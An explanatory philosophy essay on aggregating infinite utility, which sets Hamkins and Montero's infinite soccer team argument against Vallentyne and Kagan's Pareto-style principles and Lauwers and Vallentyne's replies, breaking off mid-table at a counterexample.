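# Hamkins and Montero against Vallentyne and Kagan on aggregating infinite utility

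## Vallentyne and Kagan's proposal for worlds with infinitely many people

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare. With finitely many people, there is always a sum to compare. But the universe or its future may have no end, and so may contain infinitely many people. The sum can then be infinite or fail to exist, and the theory may be unable to rank the outcomes. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for principles that rank infinite outcomes while still ranking finite ones by their sums. In 1997 the moral philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan published a family of such principles in *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory*. The simplest of them implies that an outcome is better if everyone in it is better off. Three years later the mathematician Joel David Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara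 Montero denied this in *With Infinite Utility, More Needn't Be Better*.

### The puzzle

Vallentyne and Kagan begin with two worlds in which time has no first moment and no last. In one world every moment contains 2 units of value, and in the other every moment contains 1. Call them Twos and Ones:

Twos: …, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …
Ones: …, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Twos looks better whether the entries stand for moments or for the whole lives of infinitely many people. But the total is infinite in both worlds.

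Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that infinite sets come in different sizes, which he measured with infinite numbers called cardinals. Cardinals don't distinguish the total value in Ones from the total in Twos, because doubling an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged. If we number the units of value in Ones 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can number those in Twos the same way, giving units 1 and 2 to one moment, 3 and 4 to another, 5 and 6 to a third, and so on. Each unit in Twos then pairs with the unit in Ones that has the same number, and none are left over in either world, so the two worlds contain the same amount of value by Cantor's measure.

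The problem also affects how utilitarianism evaluates actions. Suppose that everything an agent could do leads to the same infinite total. Vallentyne wrote in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality* (1994) that utilitarianism then seems to make every action permissible, make every action impermissible, or leave open which actions are permissible.

In *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004), Lauwers and Vallentyne trace the problem back to the economist Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and then to Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who each worked on it in 1965; among philosophers, Krister Segerberg found it independently in 1976. Giving later welfare less weight would often keep the totals finite, but Ramsey rejected this as "ethically indefensible", as quoted in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020).

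### Worlds, locations and structure

A world here is a complete outcome, which we can describe by listing how much value is at each location. A location is whatever bears value according to the theory, such as a person, a time or a region of space. A theory is finitely additive if it ranks worlds with finitely many locations by the sum of the values there. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, with people as the locations and welfare as the value. Vallentyne and Kagan's principles are meant for people who already accept adding in the finite case. An egalitarian, who cares how welfare is distributed, disagrees with the additive theory itself, and principles for infinite worlds won't settle that disagreement.

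The choice of locations can reverse a theory's ranking of two infinite worlds. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, gives a version of an example by James Cain in which a new person is born in every period and each lives for two periods, a bad one and then a good one. The first person gets −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64. Each life as a whole is well worth living, but every period has a negative total because it includes the bad half of somebody's life, which outweighs any good in that period. The totals are −2, −4, −16, −64 and so on. Jonsson's world is therefore better for every person, but worse in every period, than a world where the same people live at the same times and nothing good or bad ever happens to them. The two rankings can't conflict like this in a finite world, because adding by person and adding by period give the same total. In the infinite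 case a theorist has to choose the basic locations before ranking anything, and utilitarians mostly choose people.

Some locations also have a natural structure, meaning an intrinsic order or distance. Times are naturally ordered from earlier to later, but Jonsson reports near consensus that people have no natural order. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that a theory whose ranking depends on listing people by date or place of birth gives moral weight to when and where people live, which classical utilitarians rejected. He also complains that Vallentyne and Kagan never clearly define what makes an order natural, though for people, at least, the definition matters little. The examples below list people from left to right only for convenience in printing.

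### When an infinite total exists

Some worlds with infinitely many people are easy to compare because their total welfare is finite. If one person has 1/2 a unit of welfare, another 1/4, another 1/8 and so on without end, the total is exactly 1. If a second world has one person at 0.9 and infinitely many at 0, its total is 0.9, so the first world is better. Lauwers and Vallentyne use the name Sum for the principle that if two worlds both have well-defined finite totals, those totals rank them. Hamkins and Montero also accept it.

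What "well-defined" means depends on whether the locations have an order. Values at different times can be added from earlier to later, and the total is the number that the running sum approaches. Because people have no natural order, their total is well-defined only if every way of listing them gives the same finite sum. Mathematicians call this absolute convergence, and it holds exactly when the positive values alone have a finite sum and so do the negative values.

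Lauwers and Vallentyne give a series that fails the test:

1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + …

Added in this order, the terms give a running total that approaches about 0.307. But the positive terms alone (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, …) add up to infinity. So one can add enough of them to raise the total by at least 1 before subtracting 1/3, then enough to raise it by at least 1 again before subtracting 1/5, and so on. Every term is still included, but the running total grows without limit because each subtraction lowers it by at most 1/3. If the terms are the welfare levels of infinitely many people, that world has no total, because the figure 0.307 depends on the order in which the people are listed.

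Bostrom gives a starker example, with infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1. We can count everyone by taking two happy people for each unhappy one, and the running total then tends to plus infinity. If we reverse the ratio, we still count everyone, but the total tends to minus infinity.

### The Basic Idea and Weak Pareto

Sum cannot rank Twos and Ones, because both totals are infinite under every listing. Vallentyne and Kagan instead compare finite parts of the worlds, where adding still works. In Bostrom's rendering, their first principle, the Basic Idea, is that if two worlds have exactly the same locations, and one is better relative to any finite set of those locations, then it is better overall. Any ten people, or any ten million, have more total welfare in Twos than in Ones, so Twos is better.

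Weak Pareto is the principle that if two worlds have the same locations and every location has more value in the first, the first is better. Lauwers and Vallentyne describe it as a special case of the Basic Idea. For an additive theory, the two conditions pick out the same pairs of worlds. A world that is better on all finite sets has more value at each location, because a single location is a finite set, and more value at each location means a larger sum over any finite set. Hamkins and Montero use the name Basic Idea for Weak Pareto, as Askell (2018) notes in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, which can confuse anyone reading the two papers together.

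Utilitarians have an obvious reason to favor Weak Pareto. The sum matters to them because it settles conflicts in which some people gain and others lose, and there is no such conflict when everyone gains. Askell quotes Vallentyne calling Pareto a "core commitment of utilitarianism" that, in infinite worlds, captures the spirit of the view better than comparing totals does. In *Infinity in ethics* (2001), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vallentyne describes a closely related condition as seemingly central to additive theories. Under this condition, a world is better if it has more value at some locations and no less at any other.

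That supports the principle but doesn't prove it. With finitely many people, Weak Pareto needs no separate defence, because the total rises whenever everyone gains, and the total is what counts. But with infinitely many people, everyone can gain while the total stays at the same infinity. Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge that Pareto principles and Sum are independent in the infinite case. Someone who holds that utilitarians valued everyone's gain only because it raised the total can therefore accept Sum without accepting Weak Pareto.

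### SBI1

The Basic Idea is also very limited. Bostrom compares Twos with a world where one person has 3 and everybody else has 1:

Twos: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …
One lucky person: 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, …

In Twos, one person loses a unit and infinitely many gain one, but the Basic Idea does not apply because Twos is worse relative to the set that contains only the lucky person. Vallentyne and Kagan's remedy was a "strengthened basic idea" (SBI1), which covers two worlds, U and V, with exactly the same locations. Under SBI1, U is better than V if, whichever finite set of locations we start from, we can add finitely many more to reach a set where U has a secure lead. The lead is secure if, for some fixed k above zero, U's total is at least k higher than V's on that set and stays at least k higher whenever we add finitely many further locations.

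It may help to picture this as a game between a defender of U and a sceptic:

1. The sceptic picks any finite set of locations.
2. The defender adds finitely many more and names a positive number k.
3. The sceptic adds finitely many more again, as many as he likes and whichever he likes.

The defender wins if U's total over the resulting set exceeds V's by at least k. If she can win whatever the sceptic does, U is better than V.

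One finite set is enough for the defender if she knows that U leads by at least k on it and on every enlargement of it. She can then answer any opening by adding that set to whatever the sceptic picked.

Twos leads Ones by n units on any set of n people, so k = 1 works for the defender on any set of at least one person. Against the world with one lucky person, Twos leads by n − 2 if the set includes the lucky person and by n if it doesn't, so the defender needs at least three people for k = 1 to work.

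Even a large loss to one person doesn't change the ranking. If one person in Twos drops from 2 to minus a million, that person is 1,000,001 units worse off than in Ones, while everybody else is still one unit better off. On any set of 1,000,003 people or more, the altered Twos leads by at least one unit, so it is still better under SBI1. Some readers will find this repugnant, but a total utilitarian already accepts the same trade in a finite population of 1,000,003, and SBI1 only extends that judgment to infinite populations.

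SBI1 also covers a case that Weak Pareto misses. If one person in Twos goes from 2 to 3 and everyone else stays the same, the new world's lead is exactly 1 once the set includes that person, and it stays there. The same reasoning works for any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, so SBI1 yields Strong Pareto, the principle that one world is better than another with the same locations if no location has less value in it and at least one has more.

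### What k is for

The number k looks like fuss, and Bostrom leaves it out of his main statement of SBI1 as a complication that does not affect his argument. There are worlds for which it does matter:

Lump: 1, 0, 0, 0, …
Halves: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …

For the first person alone, Lump's total is 1/2 higher than that of Halves. The lead falls to 1/4 when we add the second person and to 1/8 when we add the third, and over the first n people it is 1/2ⁿ. It never reaches zero, because finitely many terms of Halves always add up to less than 1. So Lump has the higher total on every finite set that contains the first person, and it would be the better world if that were enough.

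But both worlds have a well-defined total of 1, so by Sum they are equally good. Requiring a fixed k removes the clash. Suppose k is 1/1000. Once the set includes the first ten people, Lump's lead is at most 1/1024, which is less than k. The same happens for any smaller k once the set includes enough of the first people in the sequence. SBI1 therefore does not place Lump above Halves, which is consistent with Sum.

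SBI1 still ranks one world above another when their totals really differ. For example, Halves has a higher total than the world with one person at 0.9 and everybody else at 0. The first four people in Halves have 0.9375 between them, a lead of 0.0375 over the other world's total, and every further person adds to that lead. Like Sum, SBI1 therefore ranks Halves higher, with k = 0.0375.

### Where SBI1 gives no ranking

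SBI1 runs out when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose by amounts that do not shrink away. One of Bostrom's examples has this pattern:

3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …
4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

Half of the people are one unit worse off in the upper world than in the lower one, and half are two units better off. SBI1 ranks neither world above the other. If the upper world has the higher total for some finite set of people, we can add enough people who are worse off there to the set that it no longer does. If the lower world has the higher total, we can add people who are better off in the upper world instead. Lauwers and Vallentyne later proved that SBI1 amounts to comparing total gains with total losses, and here both are infinite.

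If the entries are successive days in the life of one immortal person, that person's total welfare so far is always higher in the upper world after the third day. Vallentyne and Kagan have stronger principles for locations with a natural structure, such as days, including a general one they call GM. These principles don't help when the entries are people, who have no natural order, and SBI1 leaves the pair unranked. This doesn't establish that the two worlds are incomparable, because SBI1 gives only one sufficient condition for being better, and there may be others.

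## Hamkins and Montero's argument from the infinite soccer team

In their 2000 paper, Hamkins and Montero argued against Weak Pareto with a story about a soccer team, which Lauwers and Vallentyne retell in their reply.

### The team and the trainer

The team has one player for every whole number, positive, negative or zero, and all of them play at once. Player k has talent k. To keep things simple, each player is equally good in every position. A trainer offers to raise everyone's talent by one unit:

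Player: …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …
Before training: …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …
After training: …, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, …

Should the coach hire the trainer? According to Lauwers and Vallentyne, Hamkins and Montero think the training would leave the team exactly as good as it was. Their argument has these steps:

1. Before training, the team has exactly one player at each whole-number level of talent.
2. The same is true after training. Player 4 now has the talent that player 5 used to have, player 5 has the talent that player 6 used to have, and so on in both directions.
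3. Two teams with the same pattern of talent are equally good.
4. So the trained team is no better than the untrained one.
5. Weak Pareto implies that the trained team is better, because every player has more talent.
6. So Weak Pareto is false.

Steps 1 and 2 are just arithmetic, but they depend on the team being infinite, with no best or worst player. If eleven players each gained a unit, the best would reach a level that nobody had before, and nobody would be left at the old bottom level.

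Step 3 is the principle Lauwers and Vallentyne call Isomorphism. Two worlds are isomorphic if we can pair off their locations, with none left over on either side, so that each location has the same value as its partner. If the locations have a natural structure, the pairing must also preserve it. For example, if one time is a year earlier than another, its partner must be a year earlier than the other's partner.

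The soccer example pairs each player after training with the next player up before training. This shift by one place preserves order and distance, so the example also works for days. Suppose that time has no beginning or end and that day k has value k. Adding one unit to every day produces the same history one day earlier. Someone who accepts Weak Pareto therefore can't answer the argument by pointing out that days, unlike players, have a natural order. The shift wouldn't work if time had a first day, because that day would have no earlier day to move to.

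### What Hamkins and Montero keep

Hamkins and Montero argue for Isomorphism because they think the pattern of value matters, not which locations have which values. Utilitarians have always accepted something like this. In a finite world, swapping two people's welfare doesn't change the sum, so an additive theory counts the two outcomes as equally good.

But no finite number of swaps has the same effect as the training, because the swaps change the talent of only finitely many players and the training changes everyone's. So one can agree that it makes no difference which of two people is the lucky one and still reject step 3, which requires indifference to rearrangements that move infinitely many people.

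Hamkins and Montero replace Weak Pareto with a principle they call the Fundamental Idea, which Lauwers and Vallentyne rename Loose Pareto. Under this principle, one world is at least as good as another with the same locations if no location has less value in the first world than in the second. Loose Pareto applies more widely than Weak Pareto, since it covers cases where some people gain and others stay the same, but its conclusion is weaker. In the soccer case, it implies only that training doesn't make the team worse, which is consistent with Isomorphism.

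The two principles together also imply that improving a single player does not make this team better. Suppose that the trainer raises only player 0, from 0 to 1. By Loose Pareto, the resulting team is at least as good as the untrained team, and the fully trained team is at least as good as the resulting team. By Isomorphism, the untrained and fully trained teams are equally good, so the team with one improved player must be equally good too. This step assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, which both sides accept. The result is the same if player 0 gains a million units, because a million rounds of training would also leave the pattern unchanged.

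That may be tolerable for soccer, but it is much harder to accept for welfare. The online essay *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements* describes the same case with people. Their utilities cover all the whole numbers, and each person gains one unit. The essay starts from the idea that we wouldn't want improvements that relabeling people could undo. But if relabeling can undo this one, then giving one of these people a million units, without taking anything from anyone else, doesn't make the world better either.

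### Players or positions

Lauwers and Vallentyne's first reply, which draws on Tim Mulgan's *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002), concerns what the locations of value are. Step 5 of the argument treats the players as the locations, but a coach presumably cares how much talent there is at each position on the field.

Suppose that each player gains one unit and then moves into the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every position now has the same talent as before. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that this team hasn't improved, and Weak Pareto doesn't imply that it has. If positions are the locations, the principle doesn't apply, because no position has gained.

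Now suppose that every player keeps the same position. Each position has one more unit of talent than before, so Weak Pareto implies that the team is better. But the pattern of talent across positions is the same, so Isomorphism implies that the team is just as good as before. Lauwers and Vallentyne assume that the positions have at most an order from one end to the other, with no natural center. They accept that the two principles really conflict in this version, and they discuss this version from then on.

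The reply therefore weakens the support that the story gives to Isomorphism, though it doesn't rescue Weak Pareto. We can easily agree that the training achieves nothing if we imagine the players changing positions, since a team plays just as well whoever supplies the talent at each position. But if people are the basic locations of welfare, as utilitarians usually assume, there is no further set of positions that stays the same while each person becomes better off.

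### When the principles conflict

Lauwers and Vallentyne note that in finite worlds, additive theories satisfy both Weak Pareto and a strong form of anonymity, the requirement that rearranging values among people makes no difference. With infinitely many people, whether the two conflict depends on which levels of welfare are possible.

If a countable set of people (one we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on) has no natural structure, Isomorphism requires us to count every rearrangement of their welfare levels as equally good. It therefore conflicts with a Pareto principle exactly when some rearrangement is an improvement by that principle's standard.

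For Strong Pareto, two levels of welfare are enough. Let infinitely many people have 0 and infinitely many have 1, and raise one person from 0 to 1. There are still infinitely many people at each level, so Isomorphism implies that nothing has improved, while Strong Pareto implies that the world is better. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) presents the inconsistency of Strong Pareto with anonymity as a basic result in the economics of infinite populations. Two levels are also enough for days without beginning or end:

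…, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …

Changing the last 0 to a 1 improves one day and makes no day worse, but it only shifts the whole pattern one day earlier.

A conflict with Weak Pareto requires more, because everyone has to gain. Suppose some rearrangement makes everyone better off, and pick anyone, say Ann. Ann now has the level that somebody else had before, and that person must have started above her. That person now has the level of someone who started higher still, and so on upward without end. Whoever now has Ann's old level must have started below her, whoever has that person's old level started lower still, and so on downward without end. The starting levels along this chain have the same order as the integers, with always a next one up and a next one down, and no highest or lowest.

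So Weak Pareto and Isomorphism conflict only if the possible levels of welfare contain a copy of the integers' order. If the levels do contain one, we can construct the conflict by assigning them to people as the soccer story assigns talents to players.

Whole-number welfare with a minimum of 0 contains no such copy, because any descent has to stop. A set of welfare levels can also lack such a copy when it has infinitely many levels in both directions. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, give an example in which some levels climb toward 1/2 (0, 1/6, 1/4, …) and others descend toward it (1, 5/6, 3/4, …). Any selection from these levels has a lowest member if it includes any of the climbing levels, and otherwise it has a highest.

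One might hope to avoid the conflict by assuming that nobody's welfare can be infinitely high or low, or even that it must lie between fixed limits. This doesn't work if welfare can take any real value between those limits. Dubey and Laguzzi use a formula that squeezes all the real numbers into the range between 0 and 1 while preserving their order. Applied to the soccer team, it gives these talents:

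…, 1/8, 1/6, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8, …

If each player moves up to the next level, everyone improves and the pattern of levels stays the same. The gains shrink toward both ends and add up to 1, so the conflict doesn't depend on an infinite total gain. But it can't arise when people's welfare has a well-defined finite total, because rearranging people would leave that total unchanged, while a gain for everyone would raise it. Sum and Isomorphism therefore don't conflict when the locations are people.

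### A function that satisfies both

When the levels contain no copy of the integers' order, it is possible to satisfy both principles. Dubey and Laguzzi describe a function that Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra published in 2011. It scores a world by mixing its lowest and highest welfare:

W = α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest

Here α is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. If a world has no lowest or highest level, the function uses the limit its levels approach. Rearranging people changes neither value, so the function satisfies Isomorphism for a fixed set of people.

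To see how it can satisfy Weak Pareto, suppose first that the possible levels are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. If everyone gains, whoever is worst off afterwards was even lower before, so the lowest level anyone has must have risen. If the possible levels have a top but no bottom, the highest level anyone has can be used instead, because whoever was best off before the gain is now higher.

But the function isn't additive. If α is 1/2, it assigns 5 both to a world where one person has 10 and everyone else has 0 and to a world where two people have 10 and everyone else has 0. Sum ranks the second world higher, because its total is 20 and the first world's is 10. The function shows that Isomorphism and Weak Pareto are consistent for some sets of welfare levels, but a utilitarian couldn't use it to rank worlds.

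Dubey and Laguzzi construct another function, which satisfies a stronger condition that they call Almost Weak Pareto. Under this condition, a world is better if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. They prove that this condition restricts the possible levels no more than Weak Pareto does. Their function also gives the same value after any rearrangement. For welfare levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, it compares worlds by counting the people at each level. The world with fewer people at level 1 is better. If those numbers are equal and finite, the world with fewer people at level 2 is better, and so on.

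This is even further from utilitarianism. Suppose that in one world three people have 1 and everyone else has 2, and in a second world four people have 1 and everyone else has 5. The function ranks the first world higher because it has one fewer person at the bottom. If both worlds contain the same people, SBI1 ranks the second higher, since infinitely many people gain three units each and at most four people lose one unit.

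Another option is to weaken Isomorphism to finite anonymity, which is indifference to rearrangements of finitely many people. Much of the economics literature requires only this. The soccer argument doesn't apply to this weaker condition. Dubey and Laguzzi cite a 1980 proof by Lars-Gunnar Svensson that some complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity and Strong Pareto when welfare lies between 0 and 1, but they also cite Lauwers's later proof that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. SBI1 avoids this limit because it leaves many pairs of worlds unranked.

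### The companion papers

In the same year, Hamkins and Montero (2000) criticised Vallentyne and Kagan from a different direction in *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds*, a short note in *Utilitas*. They argue that GM, Vallentyne and Kagan's general principle for locations with natural distances, contradicts the idea that adding utility makes a world better.

GM pairs the locations of two worlds so that distances match, and then compares totals over larger and larger bounded regions. A simple case shows how this can go wrong. Take a history that starts on Monday and never ends, with daily values 1, 2, 3 and so on. Now suppose that it had started on Sunday instead, with an extra day worth 1/2, and that every other day was just as before:

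Starting Monday: 1, 2, 3, 4, …
Starting Sunday: 1/2, 1, 2, 3, …

The only pairing that preserves distances matches first day with first day, second with second, and so on. Over the first n days, the history that starts on Monday leads by n − 1/2 units. GM therefore ranks it higher, even though the other history contains all the same days plus another good one.

Hamkins and Montero formulate a Subworld Principle that rules this out. Under this principle, one world is at least as good as another if it contains all of the other's locations, with the same values there, and its additional locations have no negative value. Vallentyne and Kagan had stressed that GM gives only a sufficient condition for one world to be better, and that they expected someone to strengthen it. This is a fair answer to the complaint that GM doesn't rank some pairs, but adding principles to GM can't remove a ranking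 that it already gives. To remove it, Vallentyne and Kagan would have to change the pairing, for example by matching Monday with Monday. The history that starts on Sunday would then be ahead by 1/2.

The note's defense of the idea that more is better need not conflict with the soccer argument's denial of it, because the Subworld Principle requires only that the larger world be at least as good. In a footnote about their own example, which involves extra money, Hamkins and Montero report that they judge the two worlds equally good in their other paper, so the money makes you neither poorer nor richer.

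Their principles give the same result for the two histories. By Isomorphism, the history that starts on Monday is as good as a copy moved one day earlier. That copy has more value on every day than the original Sunday history, so by Loose Pareto the copy is at least as good. By the Subworld Principle, the Sunday history is at least as good as the Monday history, so the two are equally good.

Donniell Fishkind, Hamkins and Montero (2002) extended this criticism in *New inconsistencies in infinite utilitarianism*. They argue that several collections of principles that are true in finite worlds and attractive to utilitarians are inconsistent in infinite ones. In their subtitle, they ask whether every world is good, bad or neutral, which we can understand as better than, worse than or exactly as good as its zero world.

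It isn't hard to construct an inconsistency of this kind. Divide infinitely many people into three infinite groups, red, blue and green, and consider three worlds:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| World R | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| World B | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| World G | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| All three added together | −1 | −1 | −1 |

World R has infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1. This is still true if we reverse every sign, so by Isomorphism the reversed world is equally good. But reversing every sign should turn a good world bad and a bad world good. This follows from a principle that Lauwers and Vallentyne say Hamkins and Montero endorse. So R is neither good nor bad, and if every world is good, bad or neutral, R must be neutral. The same argument applies to B and G.

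In finite worlds, adding neutral worlds together person by person always gives a neutral world. Here the sum is a world with everyone at −1. We don't need Weak Pareto to show that this world is bad. By Loose Pareto, it is no better than a world with one person at −1 and everyone else at 0, which by Sum is worse than the zero world. Someone who wants to keep Isomorphism could deny that R, B and G are good, bad or neutral at all, or that neutral worlds always add up to a neutral one.

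## Lauwers and Vallentyne's defence of Pareto and its limits

Lauwers and Vallentyne's main reply to the soccer argument is a proof of Weak Pareto, published in 2004. Hamkins and Montero accept Sum, Loose Pareto and the transitivity of "at least as good as", but they have to reject the proof's remaining premise, Zero Independence.

### The proof

Lauwers and Vallentyne start with an infinite team of beginners, all with talent 0, who keep the same positions throughout. A trainer raises one player's talent by a unit and then does the same for everyone else:

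Beginners: …, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …
One trained: …, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …
All trained: …, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

1. By Sum, the team with one trained player is better than the beginners, because its total is 1 and theirs is 0.
2. By Loose Pareto, the fully trained team is at least as good as the team with one trained player, because nobody has got worse.
3. By transitivity, the fully trained team is better than the beginners.
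4. Zero Independence is the principle that adding the same values, location by location, to two worlds doesn't change how they rank. So add k units to player k in both teams. The beginners become the original soccer team before training (…, −1, 0, 1, …), and the fully trained team becomes the soccer team after training (…, 0, 1, 2, …).
5. So the soccer team is better after training, as Weak Pareto implies.

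The same reasoning gives Strong Pareto. If some people gain and nobody loses, Zero Independence lets us compare the gains alone with the zero world, where everyone has 0. A world with just one of those gains is better than the zero world by Sum, and a world with all of them is at least as good as the world with one by Loose Pareto.

Steps 1 to 3 use only principles that Hamkins and Montero accept, so they must agree that giving everyone a unit improves the beginners. But Isomorphism implies that it does not improve the soccer team. They therefore have to deny that only the differences between two worlds matter, and hold that the value of the same gains depends on where the players started. Egalitarians believe something like this, because they think a gain matters more to someone who is badly off. It is an odd view for an additive theorist, who thinks a unit in a finite world adds one to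 the total whoever receives it.

### Whether Zero Independence begs the question

In finite worlds, every additive theory satisfies Zero Independence. One total is at least as great as another exactly when the differences add up to at least zero, so worlds can be compared by their differences alone. Lauwers and Vallentyne note that in infinite worlds, Sum and Loose Pareto also fit the principle in the cases they cover.

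This appeal to finite worlds doesn't settle much, because additive theories satisfy Isomorphism there as well. But Lauwers and Vallentyne point out that in an infinite world, unlike a finite one, we can match the trained players with the untrained ones either so that partners have equal talent or so that every trained player has more talent than their partner. They find it implausible that two worlds are equally good when both matchings exist.

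But both matchings also exist between the untrained team and itself, since we can match each player with themselves or with the next player down. The untrained team is as good as itself, so the existence of a favorable matching can't be enough to make one team better. The trained team seems better because each player improves when matched with themselves, but Hamkins and Montero deny that this matching has any special importance.

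Lauwers and Vallentyne's better argument concerns the zero point of the welfare scale. Suppose someone has 10 units in one world and 5 in another. If we raise the zero point by 3 units, the levels become 7 and 2, but the difference is still 5. An additive theory needs only these differences to compare worlds with the same people, so it shouldn't matter where we put each person's zero.

If we measure each soccer player's talent from that player's own starting level, everyone is at 0 before the training and at 1 afterwards. The soccer team then has the same talent levels as the team of beginners, which Hamkins and Montero agree improves.

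A defender of Isomorphism can reply that welfare levels are comparable between people, and that measuring each person's welfare from a different zero destroys a real pattern. This is reasonable, since we often say that one person is worse off than another. However, additive theories don't use such comparisons to rank finite worlds with the same people. So Zero Independence has some support that Isomorphism lacks, though Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge that one can consistently deny it.

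### When different people exist

A different case for Isomorphism comes from economics. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, consider climate policies, which affect when people have children and how many they have, so different policies lead to different future people. We could number the people in each future by date of birth, but person 1,000 in one future would usually be a different person from person 1,000 in the other. Higher welfare at every number would then not be a gain for anybody.

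They conclude that the numbering shouldn't matter, and adopt a condition called Strong Anonymity, which is Isomorphism applied to people. They also argue that Strong Anonymity follows if we can't observe who the future people are. Two lists with the same welfare levels in a different order may then describe the same future, and any future is exactly as good as itself.

This is a good argument, but it only applies to worlds with different locations, which Weak Pareto doesn't compare anyway. The soccer team has the same players before and after training, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, accept that there is a natural way to match people when the same people exist in both worlds, and that a criterion using this match might still be appealing. They also mention a more direct defence from Asheim and Zuber's earlier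 work, that treating people equally requires Strong Anonymity.

Their view has implications that are hard to accept. In the 2020 paper, they combine Strong Anonymity with four conditions they regard as fairly innocuous. They prove that one person's gain can then improve the world only if all but finitely many people are better off than that person by some fixed margin. Suppose that infinitely many people have 0 and one of them rises to 1. Infinitely many others are still at 0, so the world is no better. Asheim and colleagues thus give up Sum, which blocks Lauwers and Vallentyne's proof at step 1. Hamkins and Montero accept Sum, so they can't block the proof this way. Strong Anonymity and the four conditions also imply that adding people to an infinite population never makes it better, and can make it worse even if the added people have good lives.

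Jonsson handles changing identities differently, by taking the basic location to be the person born at a given time, whoever that is. This lets him strictly rank many worlds that have no people in common.

### Pareto and risk

Pareto principles have their own problems when we apply them to gambles. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) examine a conflict between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better.

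A variant of Cain's example, with coin tosses in place of periods, shows how they can conflict. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. Person 1 loses 4 units if the first heads comes on toss 1 and gains 12 if it comes on toss 2. Person 2 loses 16 if it comes on toss 2 and gains 48 if it comes on toss 3. The stakes quadruple with each further person. Person 1's expected gain is 1 unit (12/4 − 4/2), person 2's is 2, and person 3's is 4. But whichever toss first lands heads, the losses exceed the gains. The total change is −4 if it is toss 1, −4 if it is toss 2, −16 if it is toss 3, and so on. So the gamble is better in expectation for every person, but it is certain to produce a worse outcome.

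One can keep Weak Pareto for outcomes and reject it for gambles. Doing so leaves the 2004 proof intact, but it weakens the claim that what is better for each person must be better overall.

Jacob Nebel argues in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. He concludes that if we build ethics up from the good of individuals, value must be relative to the agent. If Nebel is right, concern for each person separately, which makes Pareto attractive, fits poorly with impartiality in infinite worlds. His argument isn't a defence of Isomorphism, though, because Isomorphism also treats everyone alike.

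### Ranking worlds by gains and losses

Lauwers and Vallentyne's four premises do more than support Pareto. They generate a ranking of any two worlds with the same locations, U and V, provided that people have no natural order. Let G be the total of what people gain in U compared with V, and L the total of what people lose:

| Gains G | Losses L | Result |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | U is better if G > L, equally good if G = L, worse if G < L |
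| infinite | finite | U is better |
| finite | infinite | U is worse |
| infinite | infinite | no ranking |

This is the Sum Preorder. To see why finite losses can't outweigh infinite gains, suppose that Carl loses 10 units and infinitely many others gain 1 each. By Zero Independence, we can compare a world that has only the gains with a world where Carl has 10 and everyone else has 0. By Sum, the world where Carl has 10 is exactly as good as one where twenty of the gainers have half a unit each and everyone else has 0. The world with only the gains is better than this one by Strong Pareto, because every gainer has more in it and Carl has 0 in both.

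Since SBI1 gives the same verdicts on which world is better, Lauwers and Vallentyne suggest dropping its "complex and arcane language" in favor of comparing gains and losses directly. The Sum Preorder also counts some worlds as equally good where SBI1 is silent:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, 17/16, …

Both totals are infinite, so Sum doesn't apply either. But the first person loses one unit in the lower world, and the others gain 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. The gains and losses cancel, so the worlds are equally good.

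The ranking is silent about this pair:

Ones: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
Alternating: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Between Ones and Alternating, infinitely many people gain a unit and infinitely many lose one. The four premises do not determine which ranks higher. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that some complete rankings satisfying all four place Ones higher, while others place Alternating higher. To construct these rankings, they list the people in some order, add up the differences along the list, and use a mathematical device called an ultrafilter to select which points on the list count. A different list or a different selection can reverse the result.

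### The transfer principle

Lauwers and Vallentyne call such worlds incomparable, which is a stronger claim than leaving them unranked. They support it with another principle, Restricted Transfers. A restricted transfer moves value from someone above zero to someone below zero without taking either past zero. If two people have −1 and 3, we may move one unit to give 0 and 2, but not two units to give 1 and 1. Under this principle, if U is better than V, then U is still better than V after any number of restricted transfers within U, even infinitely many.

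In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, the philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman showed that this principle contradicts the ranking it was meant to support. Their counterexample divides people into two infinite groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 2 | −2 |
| World 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Zero world | 0 | 0 |

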